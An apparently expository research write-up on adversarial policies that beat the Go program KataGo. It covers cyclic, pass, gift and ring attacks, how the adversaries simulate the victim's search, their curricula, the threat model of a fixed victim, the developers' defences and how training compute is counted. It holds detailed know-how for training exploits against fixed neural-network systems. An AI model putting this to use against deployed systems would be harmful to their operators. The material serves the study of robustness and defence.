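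S++ accounts for KataGo's averaging over board symmetries, which S ignores. A square board has eight symmetries (four rotations, each with or without a reflection), and a neural network may give slightly different outputs for each. KataGo can average over several of them when it plays without search and at the first position of a search. The difference seems to matter little, since S++ did no better than S against a victim with 4,096 visits.

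R corrects a much larger error. S underestimates a victim that searches, because the search will reveal some threats that the policy network misses. Wang and colleagues examined ten games that the cyclic adversary lost to a victim with search. In four of them, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but it let the victim save the stones. In some of these cases, the adversary's search had predicted that the victim would not defend, so capturing did not seem urgent, whereas R found the correct move.

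The pass adversary shows how much it can help to predict the victim's moves accurately. It trained only against victims without search, and using S with 200 visits per move, it won all 160 test games against such a victim. Against a victim using 8 visits, the adversary's win rate fell to 15.3%, but switching to R raised it to 87.8% with no further training. Giving S more visits did not help, so at least at this level, the adversary was losing because its model of the victim was wrong, not because it searched too little. Even with R, it won only 8% of games against a victim using 16 visits, because predicting the victim's replies perfectly doesn't restore the weakness once the victim stops passing too early.

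R becomes impractical against a victim that searches deeply. At 4,096 victim visits, predicting the roughly 300 replies in the adversary's search would take about 1.2 million evaluations for a single move. R's extra accuracy also helps less once the adversary has trained against victims that search. An older version of the cyclic adversary won every test game with R and did worse with S++, but the final version did so well with S that R brought no improvement at up to 128 victim visits.

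Simulating part of the victim's search may be enough. The adversary lost nine of 50 games against a victim with a million visits, and an expert found that it had held a winning position in five of those nine. The researchers returned to the last winning position in each of the five games and let R simulate the victim with different budgets. Ten visits were enough to find the right move in two positions, 100 in three, 10,000 in four and 100,000 in all five. They estimate that simulating 100 visits adds about 60,000 evaluations per move, far fewer than the victim's million. There were only five positions, all chosen because the adversary had blundered, so they can't give a reliable estimate of the gain in win rate. In full games against a victim with 8,192 visits, the win rate also tended to rise with the simulation budget, though unevenly, with 48 games at each setting.

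VM is meant to achieve this accuracy with as little compute as S. The attacker copies the victim's network and trains the copy to predict the moves the victim plays, after searching, against the adversary. The copy would learn from the unusual positions that the attack produces, and each prediction would take one evaluation. Unlike training an imitator from random weights, copying the victim's weights requires white-box access.

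### The curriculum

In machine learning, a curriculum is a sequence of tasks of increasing difficulty. The cyclic adversary's curriculum has 28 stages, and in each one the adversary plays one version of KataGo until it wins often enough to move on.

| Stages | Victim | Victim's search | Win rate needed to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Early networks with 6 blocks | None | 50% |
| 4–6 | Later networks with 10, 15 and 20 blocks | None | 50% |
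| 7–10 | Four 40-block networks older than the 2022 victim | None | 50% |
| 11 | The 2022 victim | None | 50% |
| 12–28 | The 2022 victim | 2 visits, rising to 131,072 | 75% |

The first three victims have networks of the same size as the adversary's. From stage 12 on, only the search budget changes, and most stages double it. All 28 victims have the hard-coded ban on premature passing. The project page *Pass attack* explains that without the ban, the adversaries would have got stuck on the passing trick. The pass adversary had a shorter curriculum of six networks without search. The first came from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, and the adversary moved on to the next network when its win rate reached 50%.

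The ring attack appeared late in training. Wang and colleagues had an expert review games at intervals of about a tenth of the training run. Early on, the adversary won with various tricks, and the expert could find no consistent strategy. By about 220 million steps, it was luring victims that played without search into building a large group that was short of free neighbouring points and surrounded by kos and stones that the victim could have captured. That strategy won almost no games against victims using 4,096 visits of search. From about 270 million steps, the adversary mostly attacked rings, but it still struggled against search until nearly 500 million. According to the expert, this was because the victim's decisive mistake came so close to the capture that a modest search could detect it coming. In later attacks, the mistake became irreversible several moves earlier.

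The adversary's win rate against the first network in the curriculum fell after it learned to beat the later ones. The expert suspected that the first network was no better at recognizing the trap, but made many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happened to save the group. Old networks are therefore useful for practice, but they may not share the target's weaknesses.

Tseng and colleagues found that the size of each increase in the victim's strength matters. In the fourth of their nine rounds of attack and defence, an adversary's win rate fell to 3% when they moved it from a partly trained victim with 128 visits to the fully trained one with 64. More practice against the partly trained victim didn't help much, but starting the fully trained one at 4 visits did. They think doing this from the beginning would have saved 360 million steps. For the gift attack, even going from 4 to 8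 visits was too large an increase, so they added one visit at a time.

They also changed the thresholds. At high search budgets, typically 512 visits or more, an adversary had to win 90% of its games to move on. It learns a little less from each game against an opponent it usually beats, but those games take much less compute than games against a victim that searches twice as deeply.

### Approximate best response

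Timbers and colleagues developed a very similar method, approximate best response, to measure exploitability in any two-player zero-sum game. It also trains policy and value networks on games against a fixed opponent and uses the opponent's policy in its search. Against their AlphaZero replica, the search made the same simplification as A-MCTS-S by sampling replies from the opponent's policy network, even though the real opponent used its full search.

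In games with hidden information, such as poker but not Go, the method draws the opponent's hidden cards before each simulated line of play, using the probabilities implied by the opponent's policy and earlier actions. Suppose a poker player is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak hand, always raises with a strong one, and raises a quarter of the time with a weak one. After a raise, the probability of a strong hand is 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8, so the search draws strong hands 80% of the time.

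The method grew out of local best response, an earlier poker technique that combines a shallow search with a hand-written rule for estimating the value of a hand. Against an opponent who plays at random in a large poker game, local best response recovered 65% of the true exploitability and the learned method recovered 99%. Local best response recovered 99% against an opponent who always calls, because its hand-written rule assumes that behaviour. A learned response doesn't require anyone to guess the opponent's habits in advance, which is important for an attack on KataGo because the attackers did not know about its weakness with rings.

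Wang and colleagues report that the final version of approximate best response beat the AlphaZero replica in 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. They estimate that the replica's strength at 800 visits is between that of a top-300 human player and slightly above that of the best. Both methods gradually increase the victim's search budget during training, but only the attack on KataGo also trains against a series of older versions of the victim.

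### Does the attack need the victim's history?

Under the threat model, the attacker has one fixed victim, but the first ten stages of the cyclic adversary's curriculum depend on KataGo's published older networks. The remaining stages don't need those networks, because an attacker who can query the victim's network and knows the search algorithm can run the victim with any number of visits. The ban on passing also fits within grey-box access, because the attacker can apply it to a simulated victim without accessing the weights.

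Timbers and colleagues showed that a curriculum over search budgets can be enough to find some weaknesses. But their adversary won through a scoring flaw like the one behind the pass attack, which took far less training to find than the ring attack did. Their result therefore doesn't show that the same curriculum would have found the ring attack.

Tseng and colleagues provide a partial test with two attacks on the final victim of their nine rounds, neither of which trained against the eight intermediate victims. One started from an early, pre-ring version of the cyclic adversary and won 81% of its games at 512 victim visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The other started from the finished cyclic adversary and won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. The adversary trained through all nine rounds won 59% at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

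The advantage seems to come from having practised on the intermediate victims, but the nine-round adversary had trained for about five times as many steps as the one that started early, which could also explain it. Tseng and colleagues think chance matters a lot too, because an adversary tends to keep refining the first weakness it finds, even if a better one exists. In another of their attacks, the adversary trained only against a KataGo network from May 2024, starting at 16 visits and stopping at 1,024, and won 56% of its games at 65,536 visits. But it started from an adversary that could already beat an earlier KataGo network trained on ring positions, so it too had some practice against the target's predecessors.

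The researchers trained the vision transformer from scratch, so it shared no weights with KataGo, and they trained the adversary only against the finished transformer, at search budgets from 1 to 2,048 visits. The adversary began as the original cyclic adversary, which won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After training, it won 78% against the transformer at 65,536 visits. An attacker who has a working attack on a similar program can therefore do without the target's earlier versions. However, all of these adversaries descend from a network that learned by beating KataGo's old versions in order. The researchers did not test whether an adversary starting from random weights could find the ring attack by training only against the 2022 victim, weakened by reducing its search.

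## What it means for the victim to be fixed

This training depends on the victim staying the same. Wang and colleagues justify assuming a fixed policy by pointing out that developers commonly deploy trained models with static weights. An installed copy of the Go program KataGo keeps its network until the owner installs another, even though the home page of KataGo's public training run listed 944 networks by July 2026. An attacker can therefore keep the same copy for as long as the training takes.

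### More than the weights

When the victim's policy is fixed, its neural network, its search settings, the rules it plays under and its restrictions on passing all stay the same. Its search is partly random, so it can still play different moves in the same position, but the probability of each move doesn't change.

Wang and colleagues play all their evaluation games under a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, with 6.5 points of compensation for White. KataGo's training varies the rules from game to game. Wu estimated that the evaluation rules made up at least a few percent of the training data, and perhaps as much as 20% if minor differences are ignored. No other version was more common, so the choice of rules should not put KataGo at a disadvantage.

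An attack's success can depend on a single setting in the victim. One adversary that Tseng and colleagues trained opens the game by passing several times. When it does this as Black, the victim could pass too and win immediately on compensation points, but a KataGo option called conservative passing prevents the victim from doing so. With the option off, the attack fails when the adversary plays Black. The researchers think training against a victim without the option would have produced another ring attack. That is plausible, given how many variants they found, but this adversary's 91% win rate at 512 visits applies only to a victim with the option on.

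How KataGo chooses a move after its search also matters. In matches, it judges each move by a cautious estimate of its value, the lower end of a confidence interval. Its self-play settings omit this estimate because Wu found that using it slows training, even though it makes KataGo play better. When Tseng and colleagues turned it on for the victim partway through one run, the adversary's win rate in training fell, presumably because the victim played better.

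In the researchers' attack on the vision transformer, the adversary's win rate was about 14% higher in training than in evaluation. They gave the training victim settings closer to its match settings, including how randomly it picks among moves, and lowered its visits from 1,024 to 256. With more training, the adversary reached 1,024 victim visits again. For one attack on KataGo's December 2023 network, they changed only two settings to close the gap: the cautious choice of moves, and an "optimism" option that affects how the policy network rates moves. The victim's weights were the same in training and evaluation, so an attacker who copies only the weights may still train against a victim that plays differently in matches.

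Even the number of visits does not fully specify a search. KataGo can run several search threads in parallel, which saves time but usually weakens its play at a given number of visits. Wang and colleagues used one thread in most evaluations but 1,024 threads for a victim with 10 million visits per move. The cyclic adversary won 72% of 50 games against that victim. It was probably weaker than a single-threaded victim with the same number of visits, which would have been impractically slow.

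### Rehearsal and the last move

An attacker can practice against a fixed victim any number of times without the victim adapting. The cyclic adversary lost many of its million training games, and the victim learned nothing from them. The attacker can also return to an earlier setting when training goes wrong. While training the gift adversary, Tseng and colleagues moved from 128 to 256 victim visits too early, and the win rate collapsed. It recovered when they returned to 128 visits, apparently without lasting harm.

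Human attackers also benefit from a fixed victim. Wang and colleagues point out that people on the KGS server can play a bot repeatedly and adjust their strategy while the bot stays the same. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce one of the later ring attacks against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. A victim that learned from its games would have had many chances to adapt, although it was winning those games and might not have learned that the attack was a threat.

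The attacker also moves last. The developer commits to a policy ν, and the attacker then looks for the policy α with the highest average score u(α, ν). If the developer then releases ν′, the old adversary's score becomes u(α, ν′), which may be much lower. A win rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which side trained last. Both sides moved several times between 2022 and 2024.

### Banning premature passes

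After the pass adversary beat the 2022 victim in 99.9% of games without search, Wang and colleagues made the first change to the victim themselves. They changed KataGo's code to set the probability of passing to zero after the search, unless every remaining legal move lies inside KataGo's own pass-alive territory. This is roughly territory surrounded by stones that the opponent could never capture, even if KataGo always passed. The patch also forbids KataGo to play inside this territory, because it might otherwise fill it in and eventually lose it.

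According to the project site *Adversarial policies in Go*, games against the patched victim usually run to the end and stop automatically once every point is safely settled.

The pass adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched victim. The patch also stopped the simple scripts from working well, including the one that plays along the edge. It weakened KataGo only slightly. The patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original when neither searched, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits. Wang and colleagues call the two versions about equally strong, though chance alone would rarely produce results this far below half. The results correspond to a loss of roughly 30 points on the Elo scale, the usual measure of playing strength.

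The cyclic adversary, which trained against patched victims, won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the patched 2022 victim at 4,096 visits. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched version at the same number of visits, so it was not just exploiting side effects of the patch.

The patch introduced the weakness in seki that another adversary exploited. In one example, Black is ahead and only needs to pass. Unpatched KataGo with 128 visits passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the patched version has to move and ends up 25.5 points behind. Both versions have the same weights, so the passing ban alone causes the difference.

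### Training KataGo on ring positions

Premature passing is easy to fix with a hand-written rule. It is harder to write a rule that recognizes when a ring is in danger, so Wu changed KataGo's training data instead. In mid-December 2022, he set 0.08% of self-play games to start from positions with a ring attack in progress. He chose these positions by hand from the cyclic adversary's games and spent several hours adding contrasting examples, such as the same group with different numbers of empty neighbouring points. Later he added positions that Go players found online, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent.

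A 2023 comment, apparently by Wu, on the essay *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* explains why such positions might help. A network can evaluate most groups by passing information about empty neighbouring points from stone to stone. This simple method works more than 99.9% of the time, so ordinary games provide little training signal for learning a better one. The commenter was more than 70% confident in this explanation. Two months after KataGo began training on ring positions, its evaluations of many of them had changed greatly and were still improving.

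By May 2023, the original cyclic adversary had almost stopped working. It won 0 of 50 games against that month's 60-block network at 32 visits and 0 of 400 at 1,600 visits, though it still won about 6% of games when KataGo did not search. Against the last 60-block network before the change, it had won all 50 games at 200 visits.

Wang and colleagues then resumed training the cyclic adversary against networks that had trained on ring positions. It recovered to win 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits. They stopped because of a conference deadline while the win rate was still rising, so 47% was probably not the limit. Retraining also lowered the adversary's win rate against the 2022 victim from 97% to 56%.

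The table shows adversaries' win rates against each victim, both for earlier adversaries and for those trained to attack that victim. "Continuous" and "big" are two later cyclic adversaries that Tseng and colleagues trained.

| Victim | Earlier adversaries | Adversaries trained for this victim |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 victim | None | Pass: 99.9% without search |
| 2022 victim with the passing ban | Pass: 0 of 1,000 games | Cyclic: 95.7% at 4,096 visits |
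| May 2023 network | Cyclic: 0 of 400 games at 1,600 visits | Retrained cyclic: 47% at 4,096 visits, 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 network | Cyclic: no wins | Gift: 91% at 512 visits; continuous: 65% at 4,096, 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 network | Gift: 0 of 200 games at 512 visits; continuous: 3% at 4,096 | Big: 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |

In the gift attack, KataGo makes the strange mistake of giving away two stones. It had trained with the rule against repeating positions, and its network receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids. Giving away the stones would gain it nothing even without the rule. The attack brings one of the adversary's dead groups back to life, but it works much less well when the victim searches with more than about 1,024 visits.

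After Tseng and colleagues told Wu about the attack, he found that older KataGo networks also misjudged the positions it produced. But the gift adversary won no games against the 2022 victim, even at 4 visits. The weakness therefore seems to predate the December 2023 network, but the adversary's way of reaching it is specific to that network.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift and continuous adversaries to KataGo's training. By May, the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. It fell faster than the original cyclic adversary's win rate did after the first ring positions were added to training.

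The big adversary, named for its larger, oblong rings, then beat the May 2024 network. Tseng and colleagues stopped training it before its win rate levelled off, because games against a deeply searching victim had come to require a lot of compute. It also won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the continuous adversary. The weakness it exploits therefore existed before the February update, which addressed the attacks Wu knew about but not others.

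Training on ring positions may have made KataGo somewhat harder to attack. At 4,096 visits, the best reported adversary win rate fell from 97% against the 2022 victim to 75% against the May 2024 network. The comparison is rough because the adversaries trained for different lengths of time and against different opponents. The continuous adversary also built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, which Tseng and colleagues take as a sign that fewer variants still worked.

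An attacker may not need to train against the exact network it will face. The adversary from the last of nine rounds of attack and defence won 36% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, though it had not trained against that network. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker, with the continuous adversary winning only 5% of games against the final victim of those rounds.

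### Networks since May 2024

The KataGo project released a larger type of network in May 2024, but Tseng and colleagues attacked the strongest network of the previous design. Running the larger type would have required merging new KataGo code into their modified version. In March 2026, the project announced a strong new network of the larger type, trained with a new optimizer. In April 2026, it announced a still larger network that now helps generate self-play games. The announcements cover strength and speed but not resistance to attack. Published attacks with newly trained adversaries appear to stop at the May 2024 network, so it is unclear whether the newer ones are harder to beat.

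The newest KataGo networks have at least had more training. KataGo's network names include the number of training positions, which was 3.06 billion when ring training began, 4.32 billion for the May 2024 network and 5.94 billion by July 2026. If the share of ring positions stayed the same, the newest networks have had about 2.3 times as much ring training as the May 2024 network. But the May 2024 network had 4.7 times as much as the May 2023 network and still lost to a new adversary. More of the same training is therefore not a strong reason to expect immunity, although larger networks might learn more from it.

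Researchers have also tried changing the network's design. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested ResTNet, which combines the usual convolutional layers with transformer layers, against the original cyclic adversary. Tseng and colleagues describe this hybrid as more robust than a similarly sized convolutional network but still vulnerable to some ring positions. Good results against the original adversary would prove little about new attacks, because the May 2023 network also held up well against that adversary but then lost nearly half its games to the retrained version of it.

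### A victim that learns or detects attacks

Tseng and colleagues suggest changing the threat model so that the victim can update while an attacker is still learning to beat it. They call such defences online or stateful and cite a 2020 paper by Chen, Carlini and Wagner on detecting black-box attacks. They did not test such a defence in Go.

A defender can't detect an attacker's preparations if the attacker runs a private copy of the victim, but a company that hosts its own program could catch billions of queries with even a crude usage limit. During a match, the operator sees only moves, but might recognize the continuous adversary's nearly identical shapes or an opponent that opens with several passes. An attacker with copies of both the victim and the detector could train to avoid detection.

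The long-run win rates would probably not carry over to a victim that also learned from its games. The cyclic adversary won 973 of 1,000 games against a victim that never changed. Tseng and colleagues found that training a victim against any one fixed adversary takes little compute, so a victim that retrained after its first losses would probably soon stop losing to that adversary. But it might still lose the first game, and learning afterwards would not help if the attacker needed only one win. If the attacker trained against an identical copy and the victim had not changed since, the adversary's chance of winning the first game should be about the same as against a fixed victim.

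The training results would not carry over either if the attacker had to learn by playing the changing victim itself. The victim could reply differently to the same move a week later, so stored games would be less useful. The search would also predict replies badly unless the attacker could keep querying the current network.

Tseng and colleagues trained their continuous adversary against a changing victim, a series of 17 KataGo networks released roughly weekly between August and December 2023. The adversary still learned a successful attack despite the frequent updates. But KataGo was not yet training on this adversary's games, and a victim that responded directly to each new attack could be much harder to learn against. The researchers think the adversary learned more slowly because it faced a long sequence of opponents and because it committed early to a narrow attack that was difficult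 to improve.

The evidence for the ring weakness itself depends less on the victim being fixed, because new ring attacks kept working through about 17 months of training aimed at preventing them. Letting a victim learn during an attack also doesn't guarantee its safety. The victims in Kujur's poker experiments kept learning and still lost heavily, although their attacker could remove their legal actions. A victim that learns from its opponents also gives them some influence over its training data, which an attacker on a fixed victim does not have.

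## Counting the compute spent on training an adversary

An attacker with a private copy of a fixed victim can keep training against it until the money runs out, so a win rate means little unless we also know how much compute the training used. Wang and colleagues reported that training the cyclic adversary took 14% of the compute used to train the 2022 victim. Tseng and colleagues later gave 10% for the same adversary and victim. The figures differ because the two teams estimated the victim's training compute differently, and other accounting choices change the percentage by much more.

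### Converting processors into GPU-days

Neural networks run on graphics processors (GPUs), and most of the compute used to train an adversary goes into generating its games against the victim. Wang and colleagues used four types of GPU for the cyclic adversary. To combine the compute from all four, they measured how quickly each type generated games and converted the totals into V100 GPU-days. One V100 GPU-day is the work that an Nvidia V100, a data-centre GPU, does in a day.

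| GPU | Days used | Speed relative to a V100 | V100 GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A4000 | 61.8 | 1.07 | 66 |
| A6000 | 348.6 | 1.70 | 594 |
| A100, 40 GB | 299.7 | 2.84 | 852 |
| A100, 80 GB | 222.9 | 3.19 | 711 |
| Total | 932.9 | | 2,223 |

The pass adversary needed only 12 days on A6000s, or 20.4 V100 GPU-days.

This conversion measures how many games the attacker produced, which can differ a lot from what the hardware cost. Tseng and colleagues used some H100s, a much newer type of GPU, without tuning their software for them. Under this conversion, a day on an H100 counted as only 0.37 of a day on an A6000, or 0.63 V100 GPU-days. They used few H100s, so this hardly affects their totals, but an attacker who rented H100s would have paid for far more computing power than this method counts. The conversion rates may also depend on the size of the victim's network and how deeply it searches,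 both of which changed greatly during the cyclic adversary's training.

### Estimating what the victim cost

The victim's cost is harder to establish because volunteers supplied the computing for the later part of KataGo's training. For the earlier part, known as the third major run, KataGo's developers recorded 28 V100s running for 14 days, then 36 for 24 days, then 46 for 119 days:

14 × 28 + 24 × 36 + 119 × 46 = 6,730 V100 GPU-days

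The volunteers' run continued from the strongest networks of that run. Wang and colleagues scaled up the known cost by the number of data rows, the stored positions on which a network trains. The third major run had produced about 1.229 billion rows, and the 2022 victim had trained on 2.899 billion:

6,730 × 2.899 / 1.229 ≈ 15,900

They report 15,881, although the exact row counts they print give 15,869. The difference is too small to matter.

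The calculation assumes that a row from the volunteers' run took at least as much compute as an average row from the earlier run. Two differences between the runs support this. The earlier run began with small networks, whereas the volunteers' run used only networks with 40 blocks or more, and one evaluation by a 40-block network takes about 48 times as much arithmetic as one by a 6-block network. The volunteers' run also searched more deeply, with 1,500 visits on turns that got a full search and 250 on the others, compared with 1,000 and 200 for most of the earlier run. If the assumption holds, 15,881 is a lower bound on the compute used to train the victim, and 14% is an upper bound on the attack's share. The assumption could fail if the volunteers' run reused stored evaluations much more often, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

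Tseng and colleagues estimated how much more the later rows cost. They made two changes:

- They took the cost per row from the last 118.5 days of the third major run, after it had switched to large networks. In that period, 5,451 GPU-days produced 761 million rows, or 7.16 GPU-days per million rows. The average over the whole run was 5.47.
- They multiplied this by 1.25 to account for the deeper search.

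The volunteers' run had added 1,669 million rows by the time of the 2022 victim, so the new total is

6,730 + 1,669 × 7.16 × 1.25 ≈ 21,700

or 21,681 before rounding. Each change accounts for about half of the increase over the earlier estimate.

The factor of 1.25 is rough. It matches the increase in the smaller searches, from 200 visits to 250, but the full searches grew by half. If KataGo still used a full search on a quarter of its turns, the average search grew by a factor of about 1.4. Training the victim would then have taken roughly 23,500 GPU-days, and the attack would have used 9.4% as much compute. The attack took 2,223 GPU-days under all of these estimates. If a report gives only the percentage, readers can't correct it when someone improves the estimate for the victim.

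### Why the share of games is so much smaller

The attack's share also depends on what one counts.

| Measure | Cyclic adversary | 2022 victim | Adversary's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 1.01 million | 56.6 million | 1.8% |
| Training steps | 545 million | 11.8 billion | 4.6% |
| V100 GPU-days | 2,223 | 15,881 to 21,681 | 10% to 14% |

Dividing compute by games gives about 190 seconds of V100 time per game for the cyclic adversary, compared with 24 to 33 seconds per game in the victim's training. The pass adversary used about 19 seconds per game because its victims never searched.

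The cyclic adversary's games took a lot of compute because its curriculum ended with victims that searched very deeply. For each move against the 2022 victim, the adversary's search needs its usual 300 or so evaluations by the victim's large network, and its own small network adds very little compute. If the victim replies without search, the two moves together take about 301 evaluations by the large network. If the victim uses 4,096 visits, they take about 4,400, and at 131,072 visits they take about 131,400. Two moves in the volunteers' self-play take roughly 1,100, again assuming a full search on a quarter of the turns. Reusing stored evaluations lowers all of these numbers, but a game at the end of the curriculum still takes roughly a hundred times as much compute as a self-play game.

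Most of the compute was therefore used late in training. The first 227 million training steps, 42% of the total, took only 164 GPU-days, or 7% of the compute. By then, the adversary could beat the 2022 victim when the victim played without search. At 750 GPU-days, the adversary won 65% of games against the victim with 4,096 visits, and at 1,206 GPU-days it won 94%. The remaining 1,017 GPU-days raised this to only 95.7%, though they probably helped more against victims that used more search.

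An attacker who only needed to beat the victim at 4,096 visits could have stopped training after 1,206 GPU-days, which is 7.6% of the compute used to train the victim by the original estimate and 5.6% by the later one. The usually quoted figure of 14% is the compute needed to train an adversary that also wins most of its games against a victim with 10 million visits.

Gleave and colleagues measured the compute used in their attacks on simulated robots in time steps. Neither side searched in those games, so a step presumably took about the same compute for both and the choice of unit made little difference. In Go, measuring in time steps would have cut the reported compute by more than half.

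### Whether to count the starting point

All the attacks after the original cyclic attack had a warm start, meaning that the adversary began training from an already trained network. The compute spent on these adversaries can be counted either for the final stage of training alone or for all training since the original random weights. The table gives both figures in V100 GPU-days. Its percentages are based on the later estimates of the victims' training compute.

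| Attack | Final stage | Share of victim's compute | With warm start | Share of victim's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained cyclic, on the May 2023 network | 1,155 | 4.5% | 3,378 | 13% |
| Gift, on the December 2023 network | 1,697 | 5.1% | 1,861 | 6% |
| Continuous, on the December 2023 network | 1,098 | 3.3% | 4,476 | 13% |
| Big, on the May 2024 network | 293 | 0.7% | 3,671 | 9% |
| Ninth-round adversary, on the final victim of the nine rounds | 1,005 | 3.6% | 7,337 | 26% |
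| New attack on that victim from the early cyclic adversary | 1,237 | 4.4% | 1,401 | 5% |
| New attack on that victim from the finished cyclic adversary | 211 | 0.7% | 2,434 | 9% |
| Attack on the vision transformer | 409 | 73% | 2,632 | 467% |

The compute needed to train the big adversary depends on the attacker's starting point. An attacker who already had the retrained cyclic adversary could beat the May 2024 network with another 293 GPU-days of training, while one starting from random weights would need 3,671 GPU-days to follow the same path.

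The 0.7% figure is also uneven because it compares one stage of the attacker's training with all of the victim's. The victim had a warm start too. By the estimates of Tseng and colleagues, KataGo's training between May 2023 and May 2024 took about 15,600 GPU-days, and the attacker's final stage used 1.9% of that amount. Their figure for the May 2024 network may be too high. Their formula reproduces their figures for the other KataGo networks, but for this one it gives 38,339 GPU-days from the number of data rows they state, not the 41,511 they report. With the lower number, the attack used 0.76% of the victim's compute excluding the warm start and 9.6% including it.

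Percentages can also hide an increase in the attacker's compute. The big adversary took 65% more GPU-days than the original cyclic attack, but that was 9% of its victim's compute, down from 10%, because KataGo's developers and volunteers had roughly doubled the compute they put into the victim.

The choice of which training stages to count changes which of the two new attacks on the final victim of the nine rounds used less compute. The attack that started from the finished cyclic adversary used about a sixth as much compute as the other if only the final stage is counted, but 74% more if all stages are.

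Totals that include warm starts also can't be added together. The continuous and big adversaries both began as the retrained cyclic adversary, so adding their totals counts its 3,378 GPU-days twice. If each stretch of training is counted once, the original cyclic adversary, all nine rounds of adversaries and the other attacks in the table took about 13,400 GPU-days. That is 62% of the compute used to train the 2022 victim, and much more than any single attack used.

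#### Training that appears in both bills

The 26% for the ninth-round adversary needs particular care. The attacker's bill of 7,337 GPU-days consists of 2,223 for the original cyclic adversary and 5,114 for the nine rounds that followed. The victim's bill is

21,681 + 282 + 4,110 + 2,223 = 28,296

These are the GPU-days spent on the 2022 victim, the victim's additional training over nine rounds, the first eight rounds of adversaries, and the original cyclic adversary. Both totals therefore include about 6,330 of the same GPU-days, which make up 86% of the attacker's total and 22% of the victim's.

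Tseng and colleagues have a good reason to count these adversaries in the defender's compute, since the defence could not have happened without them. If they are left out, the victim's training took 21,963 GPU-days, and the attack's compute rises to 33% of the victim's. Counting them in the attacker's compute is more questionable, because in practice the defender would have trained the first eight adversaries privately, and an outsider could neither start from them nor know how to reproduce them. The two attacks that didn't use the intermediate victims are closer to an outsider's position. They used 5% and 9% of the victim's compute, but won few games against a victim with 4,096 visits.

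#### Costs that nobody paid

Some of the reported figures are estimates of the GPU-days a run would have taken with better settings. In the first of the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues played too few games in parallel, which wasted processor time. The adversary took 703 GPU-days, but they report 238. They made a similar correction for the vision transformer because they had run it at a higher numerical precision than it needed. They report 563 GPU-days for training the transformer, which took 1,247, and 409 for the adversary that attacked it, which took 711.

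The corrected figures are useful to anyone planning to repeat the work, but they can change the comparison considerably. Based on the compute actually spent, the attack on the transformer used 235% of the victim's training compute, including the attack's warm start. This is about half the reported 467%. Both figures are far above 100%, mainly because the transformer took little compute to train. The original cyclic adversary alone had used almost four times as much compute as the transformer.

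### What the totals leave out

Wang and colleagues give compute totals for only their two strongest adversaries. They give none for the adversary that found the seki weakness, another trained against an older KataGo network, or their earlier experiments against a third network. Tseng and colleagues report compute for every adversary they named, but not for their failed attempt to start one from the 2022 victim's weights. For the defender, they omit two trial runs and a test of ten mixtures of training games, which helped them decide how often the victim should play the adversary. They also tried 21 transformer designs before choosing one.

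Training after the chosen version of an adversary doesn't count either. The continuous adversary kept training against new KataGo networks into January 2024, but its compute total includes only the training up to an earlier version, which Tseng and colleagues chose for their evaluations. Compute wasted during a successful run does count. The fourth of the nine rounds used 1,195 GPU-days, and Tseng and colleagues think a better curriculum would have saved 420 of them.

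As a result, the published figures fall between the compute needed to discover an attack and the compute needed to repeat it. Someone following the published method could skip many of the failed attempts, although chance affects training enough that a second run might get stuck where the first did not. Someone looking for an unknown weakness in a new program would need compute for the failed attempts as well.

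Testing an adversary can also take a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues note that a search of 10 million visits takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. At around 150 victim moves per game, the 50 games they played at that setting would take one such machine about 310 days. Their hardware was probably faster, and an attacker would not need to test at such an extreme setting. But any attacker has to play some test games to choose a version of the adversary, and the training total leaves out the compute those games use.

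Neither paper reports how much staff time the work took. People had to design the curricula, notice when an adversary was stalling, change settings partway through training and undo changes that failed. A Go expert also studied the games to work out what the adversaries were doing. For an attacker with access to spare processors, this labour could easily cost more than the compute.

The attacker also relies on KataGo's past training, but the count includes only the compute used to run the victim and the older networks in the curriculum, not the compute used to train them. That is the right way to count for KataGo, which publishes everything, and for any attacker who has a copy of the victim. It would understate the compute needed to attack a program without a published history if the attacker had to train practice opponents first. As a rough guide to how much that would add, Wang and colleagues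 report that the 2019 version of KataGo beat ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero after only 513 V100 GPU-days of training. Training a set of reasonably strong practice opponents might therefore add hundreds of GPU-days to the attack, if networks from a different program would work at all.

### Attacks that pay by the game

Some attacks use no compute for training an adversary. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, attack neural networks that learned chess from written sequences of moves, to test whether the models have learned the rules. The attacker plays White, always makes legal moves, and succeeds if the model replies with an illegal one. The strongest attack considers every legal move and chooses the one after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply.

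Nobody trains an adversary here, so all of the computing happens during the game. In a position with 30 legal moves, the attacker has to run the model at least 30 times to choose one. A GPU-day figure for training would be zero, and the cost per game or per sequence is the informative one. In general, the total cost of an attack is

training cost + number of games × cost per game

The cyclic adversary takes a lot of compute to train but fairly little to play each game, while the chess attack takes the same amount each time. An attacker can also trade training compute against compute per game. Simulating the victim's search in full increased the compute the pass adversary needed for each game, but it won many more games without further training.

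Balogh and Jelasity also tested random legal moves, an attack that needs almost no computing. Against a model trained on 10 million random games with the usual next-token objective, random moves forced an illegal move in 67% of cases. The strongest attack did so in 97%, so the extra computing added 30 percentage points. The gain was much smaller against other models, because random moves already succeeded more than 95% of the time. The simple scripts that Wang and colleagues tried against KataGo provide a similar baseline. The best script won less than half its games against the 2022 victim without search, while the pass adversary won almost 100% after 20.4 GPU-days of training.

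### What a report should state

- The types of GPU, the days spent on each, and the conversion rates, including how the researchers measured them.
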